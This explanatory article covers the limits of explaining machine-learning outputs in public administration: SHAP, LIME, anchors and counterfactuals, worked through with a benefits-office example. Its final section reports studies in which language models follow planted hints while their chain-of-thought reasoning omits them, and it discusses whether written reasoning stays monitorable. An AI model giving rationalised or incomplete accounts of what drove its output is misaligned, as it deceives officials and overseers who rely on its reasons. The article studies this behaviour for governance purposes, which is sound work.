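# Explaining Machine-Learning Outputs in Public Administration: The Limits of Explanation to Officials and the Proposal of Machine-to-Machine Explanation

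## What is a black-box model, and who needs its outputs explained?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its rules from past cases instead of getting them from a programmer. Public authorities use such models to score people for risk, select files for inspection and draft decisions. A 2024 survey of British government bodies found that 70% were piloting AI or planning to. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites that figure and lists some opaque algorithms that British government had already used. One graded visa applications by risk, and another selected claims for universal credit, a welfare benefit, for investigation.

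The law usually expects someone to be able to say why an authority decided as it did. Many current models make that hard because they are black boxes, meaning that a person can see what went in and what came out but cannot explain in understandable terms how the model got from one to the other. This is a problem first for the officer, the public official who must take, sign or review the decision, and then for the affected person, about whom the authority decides. Computer scientists have built tools that produce explanations after the fact, and a further proposal would have a second AI system receive the explanation and test it.

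### How a model learns

A hypothetical benefits office knows that some of its payments are wrong. It has several years of files that officers have checked and marked as "error" or "no error". A developer feeds these files to a learning program. Computer scientists call this supervised learning because the program learns from known answers.

The model is a function *f* that takes a file *x*, a list of numbers (age, months on benefit, employers in the past year and so on), and returns a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. In a typical neural network they start at random values, so the first scores are worthless. The program computes the score of a past file, compares it with the recorded result (1 for an error, 0 for none) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have narrowed the gap. After many passes through the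 files the gaps stop shrinking, and the office can run the function on files that nobody has checked. The developer chose the type of model, the learning method and the data. But Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers do not typically decide the parameters' final values, and to that extent they do not decide how the model solves the problem.

The office flags every file that scores above 0.35. One claimant's file scores 0.7, and an officer must decide whether to suspend the payment.

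If the scores are well calibrated, about seven in ten files that score 0.7 contain an error. Just above the threshold of 0.35, nearly two in three files are in order. If the scores are badly calibrated, they only rank the files, and 0.7 means "higher than most". Either way, the score describes a group of similar files. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, makes this point about administrative algorithms in general, arguing that an expert can report that people with some combination of attributes generally warrant a certain treatment, but cannot claim that the algorithm has established that any one of them deserves it. Someone at the office chose the threshold, presumably based on how many files the staff could check, and that choice can be explained in ordinary terms however obscure the model is.

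### Why a deep network differs from a written rule

Officials have long used formulas to make decisions. In the last step of its disability assessment, the US Social Security Administration uses a grid that gives a yes or a no for each combination of age, education and capacity for physical effort. Bell also recalls a 1960 rule of the US aviation regulator that barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying for an airline, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule was crude, since many pilots over 60 had healthier hearts than many younger pilots. But every pilot could read the rule, see the supposed link between age and risk, and argue that the link was too weak.

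Some learned models keep this quality. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a toy formula for refusing loans:

Score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

Each recent default adds 0.5 to an applicant's score, regardless of what else is in the file. A model this simple is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow it in full. One such model in government use is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, so auditors can see which variables raise the score. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a "glass-box" system.

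A deep neural network instead passes the inputs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for instance by turning every negative sum into zero. Without this last step, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum like the loan formula. The step makes the effect of any input depend on the others. Suppose the benefits office uses 40 inputs and two layers of 100 units. The network then has 14,301 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model, but none of them is the weight for "moved house recently". A recent move might raise the score of a claimant with irregular earnings, lower it for one with a steady wage and leave a third claimant's score unchanged. The office could print every parameter value and still not know why this file scored 0.7.

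The patterns a network finds may also make no sense to anyone. Bell gives the example of an algorithm that predicts which style of shoe people prefer from the fruit they buy for breakfast. The prediction might be right, but no legislator would write a rule based on it, and Bell doubts that an agency could use such a rule even as internal guidance for deciding cases.

The line between interpretable and black-box models is blurred. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to understand, as can thousands of intersecting hand-written rules. They attribute the appeal of black-box models to performance, especially on data such as images, where simple models struggle. The advantage is less certain on tabular records like those of the benefits office. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the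 Administrative State*, cite research in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, an opaque tool used in several US jurisdictions.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Sales distinguishes deliberate concealment, most people's inability to read code, and complexity so great that no human can readily understand the system.

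The opacity of New York City's school admissions comes almost entirely from secrecy. A matching algorithm assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. A patient parent could understand this process, but the city does not disclose it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. They are sceptical of both grounds in general. Gaming requires a factor that people can easily change and that improves their score without improving their real eligibility, so nobody can game their age or the choice of training data. Trade secrecy exists to let innovators recover their investment, which does not justify it when a public body has built the tool with public money. In any case, an agency that keeps a process secret can be ordered to disclose it, if necessary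 in confidence to a court or an auditor.

Public bodies and courts can make up for a lack of expertise by hiring experts. An officer who cannot read code can ask someone who can, and a judge can hear an expert witness. Sales warns, however, that hearing expert witnesses would be slow, costly and unlike the usual procedure in judicial review, where courts examine whether public bodies have acted lawfully.

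Complexity is the form of opacity that makes a model a black box in the strict sense, and it is the hardest for a public authority to remove. It remains even after the authority has published everything about the model and hired all the experts it needs. Zednik observes that developers usually have full access to the parameter values, yet are often the first to call for further explanation. Knowing each value does not help much when the values interact in nonlinear ways.

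Cofone and Strandburg think the importance of technical opacity "is often overstated", because an authority can disclose what data went into even the most inscrutable model, what its designers set it to optimise, how often it errs and for which groups. They are right that inscrutability is a poor excuse for disclosing nothing. But these are facts about the system, and the officer has to decide a single file. An officer who knows that the model errs more often on self-employed claimants has reason to treat a self-employed claimant's 0.7 with caution, but still does not know what produced it.

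Sarid and Ben-Zvi also set apart models whose outputs a person can verify independently. When a face-recognition system matches a photograph, for example, an official can compare the two faces, so the system's hidden workings matter less. The benefits office's scores are only partly verifiable. An officer can check the file for an error and may find one. If the officer finds nothing, the score is still 0.7, and nobody can tell whether the model has detected something the officer missed or is wrong about this file.

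### Who asks, and for what

A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to someone who does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's job. In Zednik's example, a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk value of 0.794. The clerk at the counter needs to know the format for entering a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that 0.794 means high risk, and has little use for the network's internal variables.

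The benefits officer wants to know whether to rely on the score. Bell argues that letting officials override an algorithm works only if they know how much weight it gave each criterion. Suppose the claimant has had four employers in a year, and a letter in the file explains that two of them went bankrupt. The letter is a good reason to discount the score only if the score came out as it did mainly because of the number of employers. An officer who doesn't know whether it did can only guess whether the letter matters.

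The affected person wants to know whether to challenge the decision, and on what grounds. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. Evidence that the model does badly on seasonal workers might get a file reopened without showing that this payment was correct, whereas proof that the office recorded someone else's earnings might do both. The information need not concern the model's internal logic. The model's uncertainty about a case, for example, is hardly an explanation, but it can help the person contest the result.

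In English judicial review, as Sales describes it, the court asks whether the decision was lawful and does not normally consider whether it was the best one. The judge asks whether the authority stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure, acted for a proper purpose, took account of the right considerations and no others, and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. To answer several of these questions, somebody must know what the authority took into account. If the model had learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of error, the court would need to know, and the scores' average accuracy would not reveal it.

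Developers want to know whether the model works, and for the right reasons. Amazon trained a recruitment model on ten years of CVs, and the model learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Rystrøm and colleagues stress that no single rule in the model held this bias, so an overseer had to look for it in the model's behaviour. A developer doing that work may well want internal detail that would be useless to a claimant. Because an explanation that satisfies one of these people can be no help to another, calling a model "explainable" means little without specifying to whom.

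### Causes and justifications

The word "explanation" also covers two things that Tajouri and colleagues separate. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. A causal explanation of the 0.7 might be that the four employers and a recent change of address raised the score, and a long record of correct payments lowered it. Explanation tools are designed to produce statements of this kind, whether by giving each input a share of the score (SHAP values) or by naming a change in the input that would have altered the result (a counterfactual explanation). A justification for suspending the payment would instead be that the rules allow suspension where there is real doubt about entitlement, and that the earnings the claimant declared for March do not match the employer's return.

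The office could have a perfect causal account of the score and still have no justification, since having had four employers is not a ground for stopping anyone's money. It could also have a sound justification without knowing how the model works, if the flag merely prompted an officer to open the file and the officer then found the mismatch. The justification usually matters more to the affected person. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who contest a decision need its rationale, and that a transparent system alone does not give them one.

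How much the two differ depends on who decides. If the benefits office let its software suspend every payment above the threshold with no officer involved, the decision would be wholly automated, and the only reasons available would be those for building the system and for setting the threshold where it is. In the arrangement described here, the model recommends and an officer signs. This pattern is more common. Sarid and Ben-Zvi write that algorithms mostly assist agencies and do not yet decide for them. Tajouri and colleagues call fully automated systems relatively rare, but add that a recommendation can be just as consequential.

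When an officer acts on a model's score, both the score and the officer's decision need explaining, and an explanation of the decision can hide the score. An officer who finds nothing in the file, and suspends the payment because 0.7 looks high, can still write a letter that cites the regulation and mentions "doubts about entitlement". The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe has warned of this. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), she argues that English law treats how a decision was made and why it was made as separate matters, that public bodies may offer justifications written afterwards, and that the law may need a way for the named decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt the machine's output.

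## Why do explanation tools fail to recover a model's reasons?

An officer who wants to know why a model gave a score of 0.7 can ask for a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program produces afterwards without changing the model. The best-known methods for models that score or classify records are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. In their general form, all four use only the model's inputs and outputs. The program runs altered versions of the record through the model, collects the outputs and condenses them into a readable summary. The summary leaves out a good deal of information, as an example with only two inputs can show.

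### Two models that give the same score

Suppose the benefits office's model looks at two facts about a claimant: whether she has recently changed address (x1) and whether her income is irregular (x2). Each input is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. Each holds in half of all files, independently of the other. The office might be using either of these models:

Model f: score = 0.3 + 0.4 × x1 × x2

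Model g: score = 0.1 + 0.3 × x1 + 0.3 × x2

| Recent move | Irregular income | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| yes | no | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| no | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| no | no | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The claimant has both features, so she scores 0.7 under both f and g. Under f, only the combination of features raises the score, while under g each feature adds 0.3 regardless of the other.

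Now suppose she proves that her income was regular and that the office recorded it wrongly. The office flags files that score above 0.35. With the record corrected, f would score her 0.3, so the office would not have flagged her file. Under g she would score 0.4, and the flag would stand. The officer handling her complaint needs to know whether f or g produced her score.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one file. The program first breaks the file into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the facts about a claimant. It makes many variants of the file by switching random selections of these parts off, and gets the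 model's score for each variant. Then it looks for a weighted sum of the parts, usually limited to a handful of them, that comes as close as possible to the model's scores. In symbols, it picks the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) × (model's score for z − weighted sum for z)²

where z runs over the variants and π(z) is larger the more closely z resembles the original file. The weights are the explanation.

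Model g is a weighted sum, so LIME recovers its weights exactly, giving 0.3 for the move and 0.3 for the irregular income. No weighted sum fits all four rows of f, so LIME's answer for f depends on how quickly π(z) falls as the variants become less like the file. If all four combinations count equally, LIME gives each feature 0.2. If only the nearest ones count, it gives each 0.4. If every change to the file cuts a variant's weight to a third, it gives each 0.3, as for g. The only sign that the models differ is then that the formula fitted to f scores the claimant 0.675 instead of 0.7. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the file, that no faithful explanation of this kind exists. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

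SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took over a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between this claimant's score and the average score. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in a set S are held at the claimant's values and the other inputs vary as they do across all files. With M inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

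φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much the average score moves when input i comes up, and averaging that movement over all possible orders.

Across all files, f and g both average 0.4. Under f, learning that the claimant has moved raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5, and also learning of the irregular income raises it to 0.7. The move contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. The same is true of the income. Under g, each fact contributes 0.15 in either order. So the officer gets the same explanation from both models: average score 0.4, recent move +0.15, irregular income +0.15, total 0.7.

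If the claimant's income were regular, the score would drop to 0.3 under f and 0.4 under g. Reading "+0.15 for irregular income" as the size of this drop would wrongly give 0.55, still well above the threshold. Even an officer who knows the score, both SHAP values and how common each feature is can conclude only that the corrected score lies between 0 and 0.45, because different corrected scores can produce the same SHAP values, depending on the score of claimants with neither feature.

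Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each input a share and add the shares up, SHAP values are the only ones that meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the gap, an absent input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more in every combination of the other inputs. This is a good argument that the shares are fair, but two models that behave differently can still get the same shares, as f and g do.

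Programs also take shortcuts in the calculation once a model has more than a few inputs. The benefits network with 40 inputs has over a trillion possible sets S, so programs estimate the values from a sample. They also commonly treat the inputs as independent. In real files the inputs depend on each other, so the program may average over claimants who could not exist, such as one with no employment record and four employers.

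### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the sequel to the LIME paper, criticises LIME for leaving it unclear where an explanation applies. Its example is a model that judges whether a review is favourable. LIME may show that the word "not" counted in favour of a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader may wrongly assume that it also counts in favour of "not good", when it counts against it. An anchor is an if-then rule designed to prevent this mistake. When the rule's conditions hold, the model almost always gives the same result, whatever else the input contains.

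A rule's precision is the share of variants satisfying it that get the same result as the original file, and its coverage is the share of all variants to which it applies. The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It estimates the precision of each candidate by running sampled variants through the model, keeps the best one and repeats until the estimates show with high confidence that precision has reached a set level (95% in the paper). If several rules qualify, the one with the widest coverage is preferable.

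Anchors do separate f from g. Under g, a recent move is enough for a flag, so the one-condition rule "recent move" has a precision of 100%. Under f, that rule is right only half the time, so the program has to add "irregular income". An officer who receives the rule "recent move" can tell the claimant that correcting her income would not have helped. But the program could equally have returned "irregular income", which is just as precise under g, and the officer could not have told from that rule whether correcting her income would have helped. This is because an anchor gives a condition that is enough for the result but does not show what happens when that condition is not met.

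A counterfactual explanation deals with that case directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In general form, the explanation states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Finding it is a search problem, which Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, write as

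arg min over c, max over λ, of λ × (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the original file, c is an altered version, f(c) is the model's score for c, and T is the target score. The distance d(c, x) measures how much c differs from x, and a large λ gives reaching T priority over keeping that difference small.

The method works well for this claimant. Under f, the explanation is that the office would not have flagged her file if her income had been regular or if she had not moved. Under g, both facts would have had to be different. With either explanation, the officer knows what correcting her income would do.

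Finding the closest counterfactual is harder when there are more inputs, because somebody has to decide how to measure distance, for example how many months at an address equal £100 of monthly income. Different choices make different files "closest". The smallest change may also be useless to the recipient, such as being two years younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals and letting the distance measure depend on the circumstances. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual is exact, unlike an approximation such as LIME's, but supplies only a single data point, which is not useful if it has no bearing on the recipient's question.

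A counterfactual also describes only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn, which explains the trust without justifying it.

### When an explanation rules nothing out

An officer could write down every case for a model with two inputs, but not for one with 40, some of them continuous amounts like income. The explanation then has to show how the model would treat files that nobody has tried. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, version dated 30 November) examines when an explanation can do this.

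Their test starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the score for one file rules out the models that would have scored it differently, and the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The test considers a random sample of files and every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative about the model's behaviour if, with a probability above zero, there are fewer such combinations after the explanation than before it.

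This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to restrict the scores in a tiny region around the claimant's file. Yet some explanations rule out models and still fail to meet it. A decision tree reaches its score through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few boundaries. If the recipient is told that the slope at the claimant's file is zero, this rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the recipient learns nothing about any other file.

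Whether a method meets the standard depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. The paper covers three of the methods above as well as gradients, which give the slope of the score at the file. It treats LIME only as a variant of gradients.

| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
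| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchors with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactuals found by ordinary search | any continuous or differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth, or a function with a known limit on its slope if the counterfactual's score is reported too |

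Anchors with a precision of exactly 100% are informative for decision trees of any depth. Counterfactuals are also informative if they are certain to be the closest possible, because every file nearer to the claimant's then gets the same result as hers. In practice, programs search by rules of thumb and cannot guarantee this.

The negative results all use the same construction. A sufficiently flexible function can assign any scores to a finite set of files and still produce the required explanation by changing its values in a region too small to contain any of those files. SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of files that share at least one value with the claimant's, and a deep enough tree can treat those files separately from all others. SHAP fails in this way even for models that only add up a separate contribution from each input, provided the contributions can be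 arbitrarily jagged.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so providing more of them does not help by this standard. The standard is strict, because it requires the recipient to exclude a model with certainty. An auditor who has seen a thousand explanations might reasonably think some models far less likely than others, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of argument to later work.

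The theorems have two further limits. First, they assume inputs that vary continuously, as income does. If every input were a yes or no, any explanation that ruled out even one possible model would count as informative, since a large enough sample could include every possible file. Second, they assume that nothing is known about the function, which is not true in any real office. The developer knows at least the size of the network and how it was trained. But the officer needs to know some limit on how abruptly the score can change, and the standard output of these tools does not include one.

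The paper's practical advice, which follows from the right-hand column of the table, is that an explanation should come with information about how simple or stable the model is. In the two-model example, if the office tells the officer that its model is a weighted sum, the SHAP values of 0.15 and 0.15 are compatible only with g, and the officer can work out every score in the table.

Without that information, the same SHAP values still pass the test. They rule out, for instance, a model that adds 0.6 for a recent move and ignores income, because its SHAP values would be 0.3 and 0. But the corrected score could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.45, so an explanation can be informative in this sense without letting the officer work out that score. Günther and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient.

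They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every file only if the model is already simple. If so, the tools would be most dependable on simple models, where an office needs them least. This fits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to stop relying on such tools for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

### Can an explanation be short and complete?

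*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that when a model performs well in a complex environment, no method can give an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful to the model's behaviour.

Their central inequality, for an input x and the correct output y, is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small when the model is good. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum code length per character. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every model and every case.

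Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, a completely faithful explanation allows a computer to recalculate the probability of every output. Adding a short code of about −log Q(y|x) symbols to pick out the correct output y gives a program that produces y from x. This program can't be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does this. So if the correct output is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, while the parameters of a billion-parameter model take up 16 billion bits.

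The theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, not to partly faithful ones, and Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts that matter for the use at hand. The theorem also uses length to measure whether an explanation is understandable. Readers can't understand an explanation that is too long, but they may not understand a short one either. At the same reading speed, a person could read all 14,301 parameters of the small benefits network in about half an hour and would not understand the score any better.

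There is a bigger gap for the benefits office, because the inequality concerns the complexity of a single output and a score has hardly any. A flag is one bit, and a score with two decimals takes fewer than seven, so the constant c outweighs every other term. Under the paper's definition, "0.7" is a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with this claimant's file, because anyone can reproduce the output from it. Günther and colleagues use the same string as their example of a perfectly faithful and useless explanation. The theorem has force for long outputs such as drafted letters or images. Suzuki and Wang urge regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete, and their proof supports that much better for large generative models than for risk scores.

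An appendix to the paper proves that, in some cases, a simple model with a short and complete explanation performs almost as well as the best possible model, even though the true relation between inputs and outputs is extremely complex. An office would have to test such a model on its benefits records to find out whether this is true of them.

### How far the methods disagree

On model f, SHAP gives each feature 0.15, while LIME gives each between 0.2 and 0.4. Neither result is wrong, because SHAP measures against the average claimant and LIME, as set up here, measures against a claimant with a settled address or a regular income. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on such comparisons. To find out how much a salary contributed to a loan decision, the program must replace it with another salary, and it is unclear which. The methods also differ in how much weight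 they give to files far from the original, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one weighting to another.

On real data, even a single method can explain the same case differently when nothing important about it has changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on 120 cases before and after sorting numerical inputs into bands, as an office might replace exact ages with age groups. With three bands of equal width, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of the total credit it distributes, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations shifted no more than they did between two runs on the same file. Some explanations changed substantially while the model's prediction stayed the same, though the top of the ranking never changed.

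This is partly reassuring for an officer. If the number of employers tops the list, a letter explaining that two of them went bankrupt is probably relevant however the developer has grouped the data, but if it ranks sixth, its place may be an accident of the grouping. The study also casts doubt on the remedy that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME, which was to show users how well the explanation fits. The measure of fit stayed almost constant across set-ups that produced different explanations, so users could not have detected the differences from it.

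These numbers compare each method only with itself, so they do not show how often SHAP and LIME would give an officer different explanations of the same file. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work by Bordt and colleagues (2022) and Krishna and colleagues (2024), in which different methods tended to give widely different results. An authority that can choose the method after seeing the results can therefore often choose among explanations. Research has also shown that those who supply explanations can manipulate them.

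### Debugging and exploration

Günther and colleagues still consider these tools useful rules of thumb for exploring data and finding faults in code, where an occasional misleading explanation does little harm.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, which its accuracy figure did not reveal. Similarly, the anchors for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again included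 a rule with the conditions "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

In these cases the explanation only had to raise a suspicion. A developer who sees "Posting" at the top of a list can delete the word from the messages, retrain the program and check whether accuracy falls. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses only an afternoon. Explanations are much weaker evidence that a model does not use a feature. A list that omits race and sex does not show that the model ignores them, since a different method or another file might have listed them, or the model may be using postcode as a proxy.

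Mittelstadt and colleagues compare LIME and similar tools to simplified models in science. Newtonian physics is wrong at very high precision, but it still serves engineers well because they know where it stops working. Developers who have tested an approximation can also know its limits. A benefits officer who gets two bars labelled "+0.15" does not know where the approximation fails, and she cannot test it unless the office lets her query the model. If it does, she can set the claimant's income to "regular" and run the file again. She will then see whether the new score is 0.3 or 0.4, and so whether the file would still have been flagged.

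## Can a language model explain its own output?

LIME, SHAP and similar tools explain models that return a score or a category, but officers increasingly receive text as well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a push in policing to use language models to draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming demand, with much of the uptake coming from staff who try the models on their own initiative. These models seem to make a separate explanation tool unnecessary, because anyone who wants the reasons for a draft can ask the model for them.

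Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to summarise a claimant's file, and the summary ends with the statement that her entitlement is doubtful. When the officer asks why, the model generates the explanation that the earnings she declared for March do not match her employer's return. But the file also contains a note in which an earlier caseworker called her evasive. Either the mismatch or the note could have led the model to describe her entitlement as doubtful, and its explanation might be the same in both cases.

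A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces its explanation in the same way as it produced the summary. When the officer asks why, the network continues a text made up of the file, the summary and the question, and its training makes a sensible-sounding reason likely. Within one conversation, the network can still use internal values that it computed while processing the file, so the reply may well reflect what led to the summary's conclusion, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does. If the officer pastes the summary into a new conversation, those values are no longer available. The model can then only produce reasons that would fit such a conclusion, as a colleague who had never seen the file might.

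The reply can still be useful. The officer can compare the two March figures and, if they differ, cite the mismatch as grounds for the decision. But if the note actually caused the model's output, the model may pass over the same kind of mismatch in files without such a note. Whose earnings the office queries would then depend on an earlier caseworker's irritation, even though every letter cited a correct and relevant fact.

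### Planted hints

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it could be part of what causes the answer. To test whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

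Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or prompts that attributed an answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks but often stayed the same in others, which suggests that the models made little use of the written reasoning in those tasks.

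Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the hint test to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the data surrounding the question. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an officer should not take length as a sign of candour.

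Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently on ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore used pairs of questions without hints, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They looked for models that gave the same answer to both, with a coherent argument each time. Relins and Birks cite the study as evidence that commercial models produce such rationalisations at measurable rates in realistic use.

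The low figures of 2025 came from only two models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the six-hint test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When hints changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged their influence between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The type of training and the model family predicted the rate better than size did. The best of these models do much better than those of early 2025, but the rate across all models was only 53.9% when the hint was someone's opinion. This weakness matters in an office, where an officer gives the model such a hint by writing "this looks like fraud to me, please summarise the file".

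These percentages depend on the method used to classify the cases. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, with almost no agreement between some methods on opinion hints. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the precise percentages make it appear, though no plausible method would raise a disclosure rate of 40% to 100%.

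Young also counted words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young reads this as systematic suppression. Another possible explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most things, and a keyword count cannot distinguish between the two. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), treats the gap as a measure in its own right and reports that it varies strongly. An officer who receives only the finished summary sees the text in which the hint is less likely to appear, whatever the cause of the gap.

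### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The chain of thought may be more dependable than these results suggest. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. A model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each word. If following a hint takes more computation than that, the model has to write down the intermediate steps, and a reader can see them.

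Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models. Each got 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the data around the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model would have to use to calculate the wrong answer. The main measure was how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it gave that answer when there was no hint.

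With simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B) to 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always disclosed them in its reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest result with complex hints, at 17 points, but its complex hints were of a different type from those given to the other models.

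The experiment cannot show why models less often followed hints without mentioning them. They may be unable to work out a complex hint without writing, or they may be less inclined to follow a hint once they have written out the steps. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models differ in how much computation they need to write down. On multi-digit multiplication, writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Encouragingly, models often wrote down their steps even when they did not need to, but later versions may not. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. The argument of Emmons and colleagues guarantees less as models become able to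 compute more before they write.

The argument helps a public authority with some errors but not others. A model that has to average a claimant's irregular earnings over several months may need to write out the calculation, which an officer can then check. But the influences that most worry a court are usually simple. A foreign-sounding name, a caseworker's adjective or the officer's own opinion can bias a summary without any calculation, so the written reasoning may not mention it.

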